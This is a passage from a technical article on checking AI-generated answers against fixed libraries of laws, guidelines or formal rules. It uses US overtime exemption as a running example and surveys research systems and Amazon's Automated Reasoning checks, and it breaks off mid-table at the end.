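In domain-bounded verification, a checker compares each claim in a finished answer with the statutes, regulations and judgments on a list of authorities. If the question falls outside these authorities, the system abstains, either declining to answer or passing the question to a person. The list therefore determines when the system abstains, whereas a general assistant abstains largely on the basis of its own confidence.

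### Four conditions

A system performs domain-bounded verification if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a fixed set of authorities or rules for one field, with a date and version for each.
2. A checker tests the answer after the model has written it.
3. The check can fail the answer, and a failed answer does not reach the user as it stands.
4. The system abstains on questions outside the set.

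Maintainers can update a "fixed" library, but they give each update a new version number so that anyone can later repeat a check against the same text. The other accuracy methods only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | Retrieval | Citation | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, dated authorities | Only if the developer limits the search to a maintained library | No, a citation can lead to any page | No, the model uses its training data and input |
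| Check after writing | No | Only if a reader opens the link | Partly, if the model rereads its draft |
| Check can fail the answer | No | Only if that reader acts on the result | Sometimes, but a model can approve its own error |
| Abstention outside the set | No | No | Only if the model notices that it lacks information |

Domain-bounded verification restricts what a system can output by checking each draft against a restricted library. Any model can write the draft, even a general assistant with web search, as long as the checker relies only on the library. Specialised tools that search a restricted library are easily confused with domain-bounded ones, but they restrict only the material the model draws on. Ask Practical Law AI worked this way and still hallucinated often, since the model could write anything.

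The library can also consist of company documents. Employees at the Dutch company AFAS used to check every chatbot reply before sending it to a customer. *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers* (Fransen, 2026) describes a checker that University of Groningen researchers developed with the company, using its internal documentation and a day of watching how support staff judge answers. Initial results suggest that it could save up to 15,000 working hours a year on simple questions. Wrong answers were often easier to recognise than right ones. A checker can reject an answer after finding one error, but to accept an answer it has to establish that every claim is right and nothing important is missing.

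### The procedure

Suppose an employer in Texas asks on 5 December 2026, "Our office manager earns a $40,000 salary. Do we owe her overtime?" An assistant drafts this answer: "No. The federal minimum is $684 a week and $40,000 a year is about $769 a week, so she is exempt." The library contains the federal overtime regulations as republished on 15 May 2026, the statute they implement and the judgments on the 2024 rule.

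The system first tests whether the question is in scope, which requires the date, the state, the kind of work and whether the worker is an employee. Texas has no higher threshold of its own, so the federal library is enough. If the employer were in Los Angeles, the system should abstain, because the library contains no California law. If the employer had not named a state, the system should prompt for one. A model can do this sorting, but it will sometimes accept questions that are out of scope, so the scope test needs a measured error rate too.

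Next, a program, usually a language model, splits the answer into claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) used GPT-4, and *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 nano. Each claim has to make sense alone, so it must state any place and date that the original sentence left implicit. For example, "The federal minimum is $684 a week" is true in Texas, but for most employers the federal figure is $455 in Puerto Rico and $380 in American Samoa.

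The draft's conclusion also depends on two unstated claims, that the manager receives a true salary and that her main duties qualify. A program that only splits the draft into sentences will miss both, so the developer should have the program list what each conclusion depends on.

The checker then looks for the passage that governs each claim, which may not be the one most similar to it. The $684 figure appears in at least eight sections of the republished regulations, including one on computer employees and one on artists paid by the picture. An office manager probably comes under section 541.200, on administrative employees, which refers to section 541.600 for the salary level. The checker also needs to look for exceptions. Section 541.600 exempts practising doctors from the salary requirement, but not nurses or pharmacists, so a checker that applied only the general rule would be wrong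 about doctors.

Once the checker has the passage, it confirms that the passage is in force. Lawyers do this with a citator, a database that links each case, statute or regulation to later decisions and amendments that affect it. The best known in the US are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Thomson Reuters. A citator entry for the 2024 overtime rule should lead to the Texas judgment that annulled it.

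This step is necessary even when the text carries a recent date. CustomsMobile's *Amount of salary required*, an unofficial copy of section 541.600, gave 11 February 2026 as the date of its last update check. Almost fifteen months after the judgment, the page still listed a minimum of $1,128 and a further adjustment for July 2027. The copy matched the official code at the time.

The newest official version may not be the one in force. According to the Federal Register notice, the judgments made the text of 30 June 2024 the operative one. A library therefore needs to record when the government published each version and when that version had legal force. Someone also has to enter judgments that change the dates of legal force but not the publication date.

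The next step is to check whether the reference text supports each claim. Chen and colleagues tested small entailment models, trained to judge whether one text follows from another. In the strictest version, a claim passes only if at least one sentence in the reference text supports it and none contradicts it. On biographies checked against Wikipedia, the small models matched or outperformed much larger language models that gave each claim a confidence score. A calculator is better for arithmetic. If the company pays the manager twice a month, for example, the calculator can compare her $1,667 with the regulation's equivalent minimum of $1,482.

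| Claim | Authority | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The federal minimum is $684 a week | Section 541.600 | Pass |
| $40,000 a year is about $769 a week | Arithmetic | Pass |
| $769 a week meets the minimum | Section 541.600 and arithmetic | Pass |
| She receives a true salary | Section 541.602 | Unknown, as the company might cut her pay when business is slow |
| Her main duties qualify | Section 541.200 | Unknown, as the employer gave only a job title |
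| She is exempt | All of the above | Fail, as it depends on two unknown claims |

The developer has to choose how to combine these verdicts. A strict rule rejects the whole answer if any claim fails, while a more lenient one deletes the failed claims and releases the rest. In this example, the lenient rule would leave three true statements about pay, which the employer would probably read as a "no".

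The system can now release the answer, repair it or abstain. To repair it, the model rewrites the draft using the reasons it failed: "Her salary meets the federal minimum. She is exempt only if she also receives a fixed salary and her main duties are executive, administrative or professional. What does she do?" The checker has to test the new version, since a rewrite can contain new errors. The system also has to limit the number of attempts. If a checker passes 20% of wrong answers and the model writes five wrong versions in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, assuming the checks are independent.

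Finally, the system stores a record of what it checked, how and when, including the version of the library and the passages it used. If the library covered California, the company could search these records on 1 January 2027 for every answer that relied on the old state threshold.

### HAIMEDA: checking reports against a case file

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) presents HAIMEDA, a system that helps an expert witness in Germany write damage reports on medical devices. It is neuro-symbolic, meaning it combines neural networks with explicit rules. Confidentiality duties prevent the expert from sending case files to outside servers, so a small language model on local hardware writes the text.

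Before the model writes anything, a rule engine checks whether the case file contains enough facts. For a description of damage, it accepts either the device's type, serial number and category, or the device's category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If neither set is complete, the system blocks the model from writing.

After the model has written a chapter, software extracts dates, identifiers, numbers, phrases and whole statements from both the chapter and the case file. It compares dates, identifiers and numbers by fixed rules, so "2024-11-03" matches "03.11.2024" but an altered serial number is rejected. It compares statements by combining five measures of similarity. An item that appears only in the report may be a hallucination, and one that appears only in the file may be an omission.

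| Items compared | Invented items detected | Missing items detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, identifiers and numbers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Free-text statements | 72% | 65% |

These figures come from 100 test runs per component, with errors the researchers planted. A fixed rule should not miss 17% of invented values, so in many of those cases the software probably failed to extract the value. With free text, the method itself is weaker, because two passages can be similar without one entailing the other. For example, "the $684 minimum is in force" and "the $684 minimum is no longer in force" share almost all their words but contradict each other.

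Sigloch and Benzmüller included correct statements as controls but do not report a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how much extra work the checker creates. In a comparison of only three reports produced with HAIMEDA and three without it, the expert was 30% faster overall with the system, although final review took twice as long.

HAIMEDA's fixed set is a single case file rather than a body of law, so HAIMEDA can catch a wrong serial number but not a legal standard that a court has annulled. It can also search for omissions, because much of what is in a case file belongs in the report. A law library can't be used this way, since almost all of it is irrelevant to any one question.

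### GLEAN: checking diagnoses against guidelines

In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) check the work of a medical agent that requests examinations and then gives a diagnosis. Their system, GLEAN, retrieves clinical guidelines for that diagnosis. A judge model then rates whether each step of the agent's work agrees with a guideline.

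GLEAN takes the probability s that the judge assigns to "yes" and converts it to log odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), which are positive above 50% and negative below. It adds these up over all T steps, giving less weight to early steps because the agent had little information then:

S = Σ 0.5^(T − t) · ln(sₜ / (1 − sₜ))

If the judge rates three steps at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, the sum is 0.35 − 0.20 + 2.20, or about 2.3. A curve fitted to 100 labelled cases turns such sums into a probability that the diagnosis is right. When the result is too uncertain, GLEAN retrieves another guideline. It also compares the agent's steps with guidelines for rival diagnoses, and lowers the score if those fit well too.

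The researchers tested GLEAN on hospital records for three abdominal diseases. With the larger of two agent models, a randomly chosen correct diagnosis scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time. The guideline text contributed a lot to this. With the smaller model and one guideline per case, the figure was 86% for the full text, 76% for a short abstract and 63% for an empty placeholder, where guessing would give 50%. Because the judge model was the same each time, this is good evidence that a checker needs authoritative text to read.

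Even so, with the larger model, about 11% of the diagnoses in the half that GLEAN rated highest were wrong. For pancreatitis alone, the figure was 28%. Half of the diagnoses in the test were wrong by design, so a more accurate agent would leave fewer errors in the top-rated half.

GLEAN only partly meets the definition of domain-bounded verification. Its guidelines came from a collection made for training medical models, and Zhang, Seedat and colleagues warn that guidelines can be flawed or outdated. GLEAN also produces a probability instead of a verdict, so a hospital would have to choose how high that probability must be before anyone acts on the diagnosis.

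### Setting a threshold for abstention

Conformal methods use labelled cases to set a threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto developed a version for written answers. Software scores each claim, for example by counting how many of five answers to the same question contain it, and removes claims that score below the threshold.

To find the cut-off, people label the claims in n answers as true or false. For each answer, they note the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or zero if there is none. A threshold at that level would have removed every falsehood in the answer, if the system keeps only claims that score above it. They then sort the n scores from lowest to highest. If the system should release a falsehood in at most a share α of answers, the threshold is the score in position

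k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose the highest-scoring false claims in nine labelled overtime answers scored 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.88. For α = 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.71. In the draft about the office manager, the $684 figure might score 0.95 and "she is exempt" 0.64. The system would remove the second claim. Since nothing that remains answers the question, the system should abstain.

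The formula works because the new answer brings the total to ten. If it is the same kind of case as the other nine, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. That claim therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, which the threshold removes. By the same reasoning, an error rate of 5% requires at least 19 labelled answers, and 1% requires at least 99.

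On biographies written by GPT-4, the method raised the share of answers without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%, but it removed around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised that share by about 15 percentage points by removing roughly a tenth of the claims. These figures are averages. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 labelled questions in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the results had a standard deviation of about 9 points. A team with 25 labels could therefore aim for 80% and get close to 70%.

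The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning the new case and the labelled ones can be treated as random draws from the same pool. When Chen and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by setting thresholds on GPT-4's claims and applying them to another model's answers, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled cases brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. The usual measure counts an empty answer as correct, so a vendor could report that 95% of answers are correct by deleting nearly every claim.

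A change in how the model runs can alone break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the output randomness and numerical precision of eight small models. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstated reliability in use, even though the type of question stayed the same. A change in the law has a similar effect. Labels from October 2024 would have marked "$844 a week" as true, and a threshold based on them would have been unreliable by December.

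*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) replaces exchangeability with other assumptions, including that lower confidence means higher risk and that conditions do not drift too far. The method updates its evidence after every answer. The paper's example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a fixed check of doses, contraindications and guideline citations.

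The method treats each possible threshold as a bet that at most a share α of the answers that threshold lets through will fail. Each bet starts with a stake of 1. When an answer scores well enough to get through, the method multiplies the stake by 1 + λα if the answer passes the check and by 1 − λ(1 − α) if it fails, where λ is the size of the bet. For an unsafe threshold, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose stake has reached 1/δ, and abstains if there is none.

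With α = 20%, λ = 0.5 and δ = 5%, each pass multiplies a threshold's stake by 1.1 and each failure multiplies it by 0.6. The stake reaches 1/δ = 20 after 32 passes in a row. With α = 5%, it takes 122. Testing several thresholds at once requires more evidence.

On eight sets of questions from medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics, the method released 53% of answers on average and stayed within its error budget in all 480 runs. The model got 34% of the legal questions wrong. The method released half of the model's legal answers, and 20% of those were wrong, which is within the 25% budget but is an error rate few law firms could accept. When the researchers arranged questions in deliberately difficult orders, the method stayed within budget in all 16 setups but released nothing in nine of them.

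The guarantee covers only failures that the check detects. Khosravi and Huo assume a deterministic check and leave the use of models as judges to later work. If a payroll department's check used the annulled $1,128 minimum, the method could release a long series of wrong answers and report no failures.

### Gaps, conflicts and omissions

A gap in the library can make the system withhold a correct answer or approve a wrong one. If the rule on commissions is missing, the checker finds no support for a correct claim about commissions, so the system abstains and the employer loses some time. If an exception is missing, every claim in a wrong answer can pass. With no state law in the library, for example, only the scope test could stop a wrong answer to the employer in Los Angeles. The people who maintain a library therefore have to list what it lacks as well as what it contains.

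Authorities within the library can also conflict. Ranking judgments above the code resolves the conflict over the $1,128 minimum. GLEAN combines several guidelines by taking their lowest and average ratings, which is reasonable when the ratings are noisy, but averaging an annulled rule with a current one makes no sense. Other conflicts need a lawyer. Suppose an employer asks in December 2026 whether it owed overtime for September 2024 to a manager earning $40,000 a year. The regulation then in effect set the minimum at $844 a week, but a court has since annulled it. The regulation's text can't settle what the employer owes for the months between the rule taking effect and its annulment.

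Some questions are only partly in scope. A company might ask whether it owes overtime to a bookkeeper it pays $40,000 a year as an independent contractor. The claims about salary are in the library and would pass. But the exemption matters only if the bookkeeper is legally an employee. A separate rule, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), covers that question. A scope test that looked for words such as "salary" and "overtime" would let the company's question in. Abstaining is safer than answering only the salary part, because the company could easily mistake that part for the whole answer.

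A check that starts from the claims in an answer cannot detect what the answer leaves out. Developers can partly make up for this by listing the points that each type of answer must cover. For the overtime exemption, the list would include the salary level, the salary basis, the duties and state law, and it would have caught the receptionist answer. HAIMEDA's rule engine found every missing required fact because someone had specified those facts in advance. But a list includes only what its author thought of. If the company had promised overtime to all staff in their employment contracts, an answer could cover every point on the list and still miss that the company owed the office manager overtime pay.

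## Checking answers against rules in formal logic

An answer can cover every point on a checklist and still draw the wrong conclusion. A program called a solver can test whether the conclusion follows from the rule, once both the rule and the answer have been translated into logical formulas. A model usually does the translation, and the solver can't check whether it is accurate.

### From a written rule to a formula

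Formalising a rule, or translating it into logic, starts with a list of variables. The federal overtime exemption needs four:

| Variable | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| weeklySalary | Number | Pay that counts towards the minimum, in dollars a week |
| salaryBasis | True or false | The salary does not shrink with the quality or quantity of the work |
| dutiesQualify | True or false | The main duties are executive, administrative or professional |
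| exempt | True or false | The employer owes no overtime |

Two rules connect these variables:

1. If salaryBasis and dutiesQualify are true and weeklySalary is at least 684, then exempt is true.
2. If exempt is true, then salaryBasis and dutiesQualify are true and weeklySalary is at least 684.

In SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers that puts each operator before the things it applies to, the first rule is:

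`(=> (and salaryBasis dutiesQualify (>= weeklySalary 684)) exempt)`

A developer could easily leave out the second rule because it seems to repeat the first, but without it the solver could never prove that an employee on $600 a week is not exempt. Both rules cover only ordinary employees in states with no higher threshold. Doctors and teachers, for example, need separate rules.

An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") searches for values that make a set of formulas true together, or proves that none exist. To test an answer, software divides it into premises, the facts it relies on, and a conclusion. The solver then runs up to three searches:

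1. It looks for values that fit the rules and the premises. If there are none, the premises contradict the rules and the test stops, because a contradiction would let the solver "prove" any conclusion.
2. It adds the opposite of the conclusion. If no values fit, the conclusion must hold.
3. It replaces the opposite with the conclusion itself. If no values fit, the conclusion cannot hold.

If both the conclusion and its opposite fit, the answer lacks a fact that would settle the question. Here are three answers about the office manager:

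| Answer | Premises | Conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She has a fixed salary of $769 a week and administrative duties, so she is exempt." | weeklySalary = 769, salaryBasis, dutiesQualify | exempt | Must hold |
| "She has a fixed salary of $769 a week and administrative duties, but she is not exempt." | weeklySalary = 769, salaryBasis, dutiesQualify | not exempt | Cannot hold |
| "She earns $769 a week, which is above the minimum, so she is exempt." | weeklySalary = 769 | exempt | May or may not hold |

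For the incomplete answer, the solver can find one manager whose duties qualify and another whose duties don't. The employer can compare the two cases to see which fact is missing. A check that compares claims with passages one at a time would not reveal the missing fact.

The result still depends on how the software translates the answer. The answer about the receptionist stated only that the threshold is $35,568 and that $40,000 exceeds it. If the software translates just those words, the solver checks only whether weeklySalary is at least 684. That must be true, so the answer passes. The solver detects the omission only if the software also translates the conclusion the employer would infer, "yes, she is exempt."

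### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this kind of checking as Automated Reasoning checks. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document such as a benefits policy, and models extract variables and rules from it. A "fidelity report" scores how fully and accurately the rules represent the document, and links each rule to the statements it is based on. The customer reviews the rules, tests them on sample questions and saves a version that can't be edited.

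AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* advises writing rules in if-then form. If a customer enters the bare statement "weeklySalary is at least 684", the solver will treat it as a fact about every employee. A question about someone earning $577 a week will then contradict the rules instead of producing the answer "not exempt".

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a later version with the same title (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives detailed results. When an assistant answers a question, three models separately translate the exchange into premises and conclusions. A solver compares the translations, and by default all three must support a claim before the service gives a verdict on it. If two models translate an answer as "exempt" and one as "not exempt", the service reports an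 ambiguous translation. Otherwise the verdict is Valid (must hold), Invalid (cannot hold), Satisfiable (may or may not hold) or Impossible (the premises contradict the rules). The service also reports text that it can't translate or that is too complex.

In one of the paper's examples, a solver found a possibility that two language models missed. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and 10% tax brings the total to $35.75. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot says no. But visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents each and use them as dollars, although this limits the discount to 25%. With 15 credits, the total falls to $35.34. The solver returned Satisfiable, with one case in which the visitor can't afford entry and another in which they can. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer,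 but those models are now old, and newer ones may well find the credit option.

The service does not by itself meet the four conditions of domain-bounded verification. It returns findings but doesn't block answers, so the customer's own software has to stop a failed answer from reaching the user. It also ignores text unrelated to the policy and can't report that an answer is off topic, so the customer has to add a scope test.

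### What "up to 99%" measures

The launch announcement, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), doesn't define "verification accuracy". The figure probably refers to what Bayless and colleagues call soundness, which they reported as above 99% three months later. An and colleagues define it as

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

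They tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents, three times each. About a third of the answers were wrong, incomplete or unanswerable from the document, mostly because the researchers had removed a condition or reversed a conclusion. With all three translations required to agree, the results were:

| | Approved as Valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
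| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

The service wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and 42.4% of its decisions were right. The 10 wrong approvals were 5.6% of the 179 answers it approved.

A checker can score high on soundness without being useful. One that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 99% if the assistant gave wrong answers only 1% of the time. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention and report it alongside the share of correct answers approved. They chose it because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval. The advertisement reports only soundness, the more flattering of the two figures.

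The comparison with models as judges is also closer than the headline suggests:

| Checker | Correct answers approved | Approved answers that should have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Solver, one translation | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three model judges must agree | 32.4% | 7.6% |

With one translation, the solver did about as well as the panel of judges. Requiring three translations to agree lowered the error rate but also roughly halved the number of correct answers approved. The models wrote the rules in this test and no human reviewed them, so a customer who corrects the rules should get better results.

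An and colleagues argue that an unapproved answer is not a failure, because a model can revise it using the solver's feedback. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. Amazon's service judged those answers, so some of the gain could come from wrong answers that eventually passed. A separate test on 14 unanswerable questions suggests that this risk is much greater with lenient checkers. After up to ten revisions, Amazon's service approved an answer to one of the 14 questions, a panel of three model judges approved answers to nine, and each of three more lenient checkers approved answers to all 14.

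### Does a proof guarantee the answer?

AWS describes its checks as "mathematically verifiable", and a Valid result does rest on a proof. The argument that this proof guarantees the answer has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The formal rules are complete, correct and in force.
2. The translation preserves the meaning of the answer.
3. The facts in the premises are true.
4. The solver has proved that the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises.
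5. Therefore, the answer is right.

The solver establishes only the fourth premise, though it does this very well and another program can check the proof. The other three premises depend on people and models.

A solver can prove a wrong answer if its rules contain an error. If a developer had formalised the Code of Federal Regulations in March 2026, the first rule would have set the weekly salary threshold at $1,128 instead of $684. The solver would then have proved that a manager on $769 a week is not exempt from overtime pay. Tests for contradictions would not have exposed the mistake. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) reports planting one error at a time in 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Every altered set remained consistent, including one with a rule that required the opposite of the correct action when the dialysis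 fluid was too cold.

Exceptions are a common source of faulty rules. An and colleagues formalised Ryanair's refund policy, in which an early passage denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and a later one grants refunds to passengers denied boarding. The models turned both statements into rules without exceptions, so a correct answer about denied boarding came back as Impossible. The overtime rules would have the same problem if someone added "practising doctors are exempt" without changing the second rule, since a doctor on $600 a week would be both exempt and not exempt.

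A person spent several hours correcting the Ryanair rules. On 62 test answers, the corrections raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two of 18 to none. That is encouraging, but 18 wrong answers are too few to rule out that the system approves as many as 15% of wrong answers, and the person had used some of the tests while making the corrections.

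Hall and Eiers's system, VERIMED, uses a solver to find ambiguous wording. A model translates each requirement five times, and the solver searches for values that satisfy one version but not another. Twelve of the 64 dialysis requirements produced conflicting versions. Two of those requirements set different limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200. In the overtime rule, a translation that used "more than 684" instead of "at least 684" would fail employees who earn exactly the minimum salary.

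After a model rewrote the twelve requirements, all the translations agreed. This agreement shows the new wording is clear, but not that it matches what the engineers meant. In the system's best result, the share of approved answers to 65 questions about the machine rose from 55.4% to 98.5% when the model could revise its answers using counterexamples from the solver. But the same solver and rules were used for both feedback and scoring, so an answer that followed a mistaken rule would still have been approved. Hall and Eiers state that they do not directly measure whether the formal rules match the original requirements.

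Researchers outside Amazon also regard translation as the hard part. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* calls it the key challenge in combining models with solvers. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports that the main obstacle to formalising driving law was a shortage of basic statements from which to build formulas.

A missing variable can also allow a wrong answer to pass. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the result might be Valid. A Valid result covers only what the variables capture. An overtime answer might state, "The minimum is $1,128. She has a fixed salary of $1,200 a week and administrative duties, so she is exempt." The conclusion follows, but no variable represents the minimum, so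 the false figure would not be checked.

The solver treats the facts it is given as true. If an employer says that a salary is fixed but cuts it in slow weeks, the proof will rest on a false premise, and its conclusion may be wrong for the actual employee.

Researchers also differ in what they ask the solver to prove. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) formalised the rules of CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, and checked counties' explanations for 50 decisions. The system accepts an explanation if it is consistent with the rules, even if the decision doesn't follow from it, so it would accept the incomplete overtime answer. It distinguished the original decisions from reversed ones in 90 to 100% of cases, depending on the category, but the reversed cases were easy because each explanation directly contradicted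 its decision.

Their worked example also shows how a wrong rule can go unnoticed. A county had ended benefits for a man who lived alone and had an income of $2,678.41 a month. The system used a limit of $2,082, but according to the hearing record that limit applies to households with a special status, and the ordinary limit is $1,354. His income exceeded both limits, so the verdict was the same. With an income of $1,700 and no special status, the wrong limit would have changed the verdict.

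### Conditions that need judgment

The overtime formalisation represents the hardest legal question as a single variable, dutiesQualify. Someone still has to decide whether an office manager's main duties are administrative in the legal sense. This is a judgment condition because it needs interpretation or weighing. Whether $769 is at least $684 is a decidable condition, which a fixed procedure can settle from stated facts.

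A single sentence can contain both conditions that code can check and conditions that require judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. If software treats materiality as decidable, it may approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict. Nobody will review the mistake, because the system won't pass the case to a person. Sending the dates to a judge, by contrast, only wastes time and money.

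Rhodes tested whether models can sort conditions into these two kinds. The study used 832 conditions and four models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Repeating the task with different instructions and wordings produced about 22,000 labels. Of the conditions, 200 came from existing tests in which the right label is clear, such as a required format (decidable) or the quality of a piece of writing (judgment). The rest were harder:

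| Source of conditions | Number | Share on which the models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 175 | 65% |
| Guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator | 56 | 52% |
| Rules for an AI agent that handles credit | 73 | 33% |
| Conditions written for the study | 328 | 23% |

To compare pairs of models, Rhodes used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

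If two models agree on 70% of conditions and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4. κ was between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases, but only between 0.20 and 0.50 on the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Some of the percentages below follow from the published counts.

| Model | Regulations: judgment conditions called decidable | Regulations: decidable conditions called judgment | Agent rules: judgment conditions called decidable |
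|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on the agent's rules. Rhodes attributes the difference to the agent's rules looking mechanical, because they name data fields such as "customer_consent_logged". A developer who chose GPT-4o for its caution on regulations would therefore have chosen poorly for the credit agent. The agent figures are imprecise, though, because they rest on only 24 judgment conditions.

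The models disagree on regulations partly because they differ in strictness. GPT-4o labeled 41 conditions decidable, and Llama labeled 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's. But some models also labeled the same condition inconsistently. When Rhodes put neutral wording around the conditions, GPT-4o changed its label for 44% of the disputed ones and 7% of the undisputed ones. Claude Opus changed 33% and 5%. Claude Sonnet and Llama showed no clear effect of this kind.

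More detailed instructions with worked examples reduced disagreement between the models on the AI Act from 65% to 34%, but the new agreement was often wrong. On 71 regulatory conditions where the models newly agreed, they matched the reference label only 57.7% of the time, whereas labeling every condition decidable would have scored 74.6%. A different set of equally correct examples raised the models' score to 75.9%, so the result depended heavily on which examples Rhodes wrote.

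A model supplied the reference labels for all 231 regulatory conditions, so the error rates on regulations are uncertain. The disagreement figures don't depend on those labels, because they only compare the models with one another. Rhodes also had one person label 53 FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Agreement among the models was similarly low on these rules (κ of 0.34 to 0.48), but all four erred mainly on the side of caution. The evidence that models disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence that they err in opposite directions.

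The models are also old. Rhodes later added a model trained to reason at length, which classified 92% of the agent's judgment conditions as decidable, but it had only 14 billion parameters. The study doesn't establish how well today's leading models would perform.

### COVER: testing the check instead of the label

Rhodes's alternative, COVER (corroborate-then-verify), uses the models' labels only to choose which conditions to check automatically. When all four models labelled a regulatory condition decidable, the label matched the reference 97% of the time, but these labels covered only about a fifth of the decidable conditions. On the agent's rules, the match rate fell to 83% because the models made the same mistakes.

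A model then writes a check for each nominated condition, consisting of facts to read from a record and a rule to apply to them. COVER accepts the check only if it passes four tests:

1. The check does more than restate the condition as a yes-or-no question.
2. It reads facts from fields that the agent can't write.
3. Its result changes when someone changes those facts.
4. Its result stays the same when someone rewords the record.

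A check on dutiesQualify would fail the first test, because whoever sets that variable still has to decide whether the duties qualify. A check that confirms customer consent by reading a field the agent fills in itself would fail the second test. For overtime, a salary from the payroll system is better evidence than the assistant's own note of what the employer said.

Rhodes tested COVER on the credit agent's 73 rules with 36 invented records. COVER accepted 20 conditions, three of them wrongly. Using agreement among the four models instead led to 41 acceptances, seven of them wrong. COVER let through fewer errors mainly because it automated half as much. On the half of the conditions Rhodes set aside for a final test, one in ten acceptances was wrong with COVER, compared with two in 19 with agreement alone. Rhodes reports that COVER missed its target of being more precise while automating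 a comparable amount.

An earlier version accepted a check if it reproduced a model judge's verdicts on new cases. That measured whether the check was repeatable, but a repeatable check can still repeat the judge's mistakes. COVER also has a gap, because a check can pass all four tests and still cover only part of a condition. For example, one of the agent's rules had three clauses, and its check tested only one of them.

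A payroll department can avoid much of this difficulty because a library for one field contains a known list of conditions, and a lawyer can label each one in advance. Software can then compare the salary with the minimum and send every question about duties to a person. The agents Rhodes studied, by contrast, meet unsorted rules while they work and have no person available to sort them.

### Rules without a solver

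Some systems use explicit rules without a solver. In *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), a strong model turns a policy into narrow questions, which a small model answers, and ordinary code, which combines the answers. For example, a policy might require a support chatbot to pass a conversation to a person once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. The small model judges whether each message repeats the problem, and the code counts the repeats.

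This division of labour worked well on four policy tasks. The small model gpt-5.4-nano scored between 38 and 60% when it received the whole policy at once, and between 78 and 87% with SCOPE. SCOPE's verdicts were also more stable. When Mazza and Levi ran one task five times, the verdict changed at least once in 5 to 7% of cases for two open-weight models using SCOPE, compared with 37% for gpt-5.5 and 26% for gemini-3.1-pro without it. However, Mazza and Levi acknowledge that correctness depends on the strong model's reading of the policy. If it misreads the policy when it builds the program, the program will consistently repeat the error.

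VERAFI, short for "Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence", is a harder case. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026), in *VERAFI*, tested it on questions about the financial filings of four companies:

| System | Factual correctness |
|---|---|
| Retrieval with re-ranking | 52.4% |
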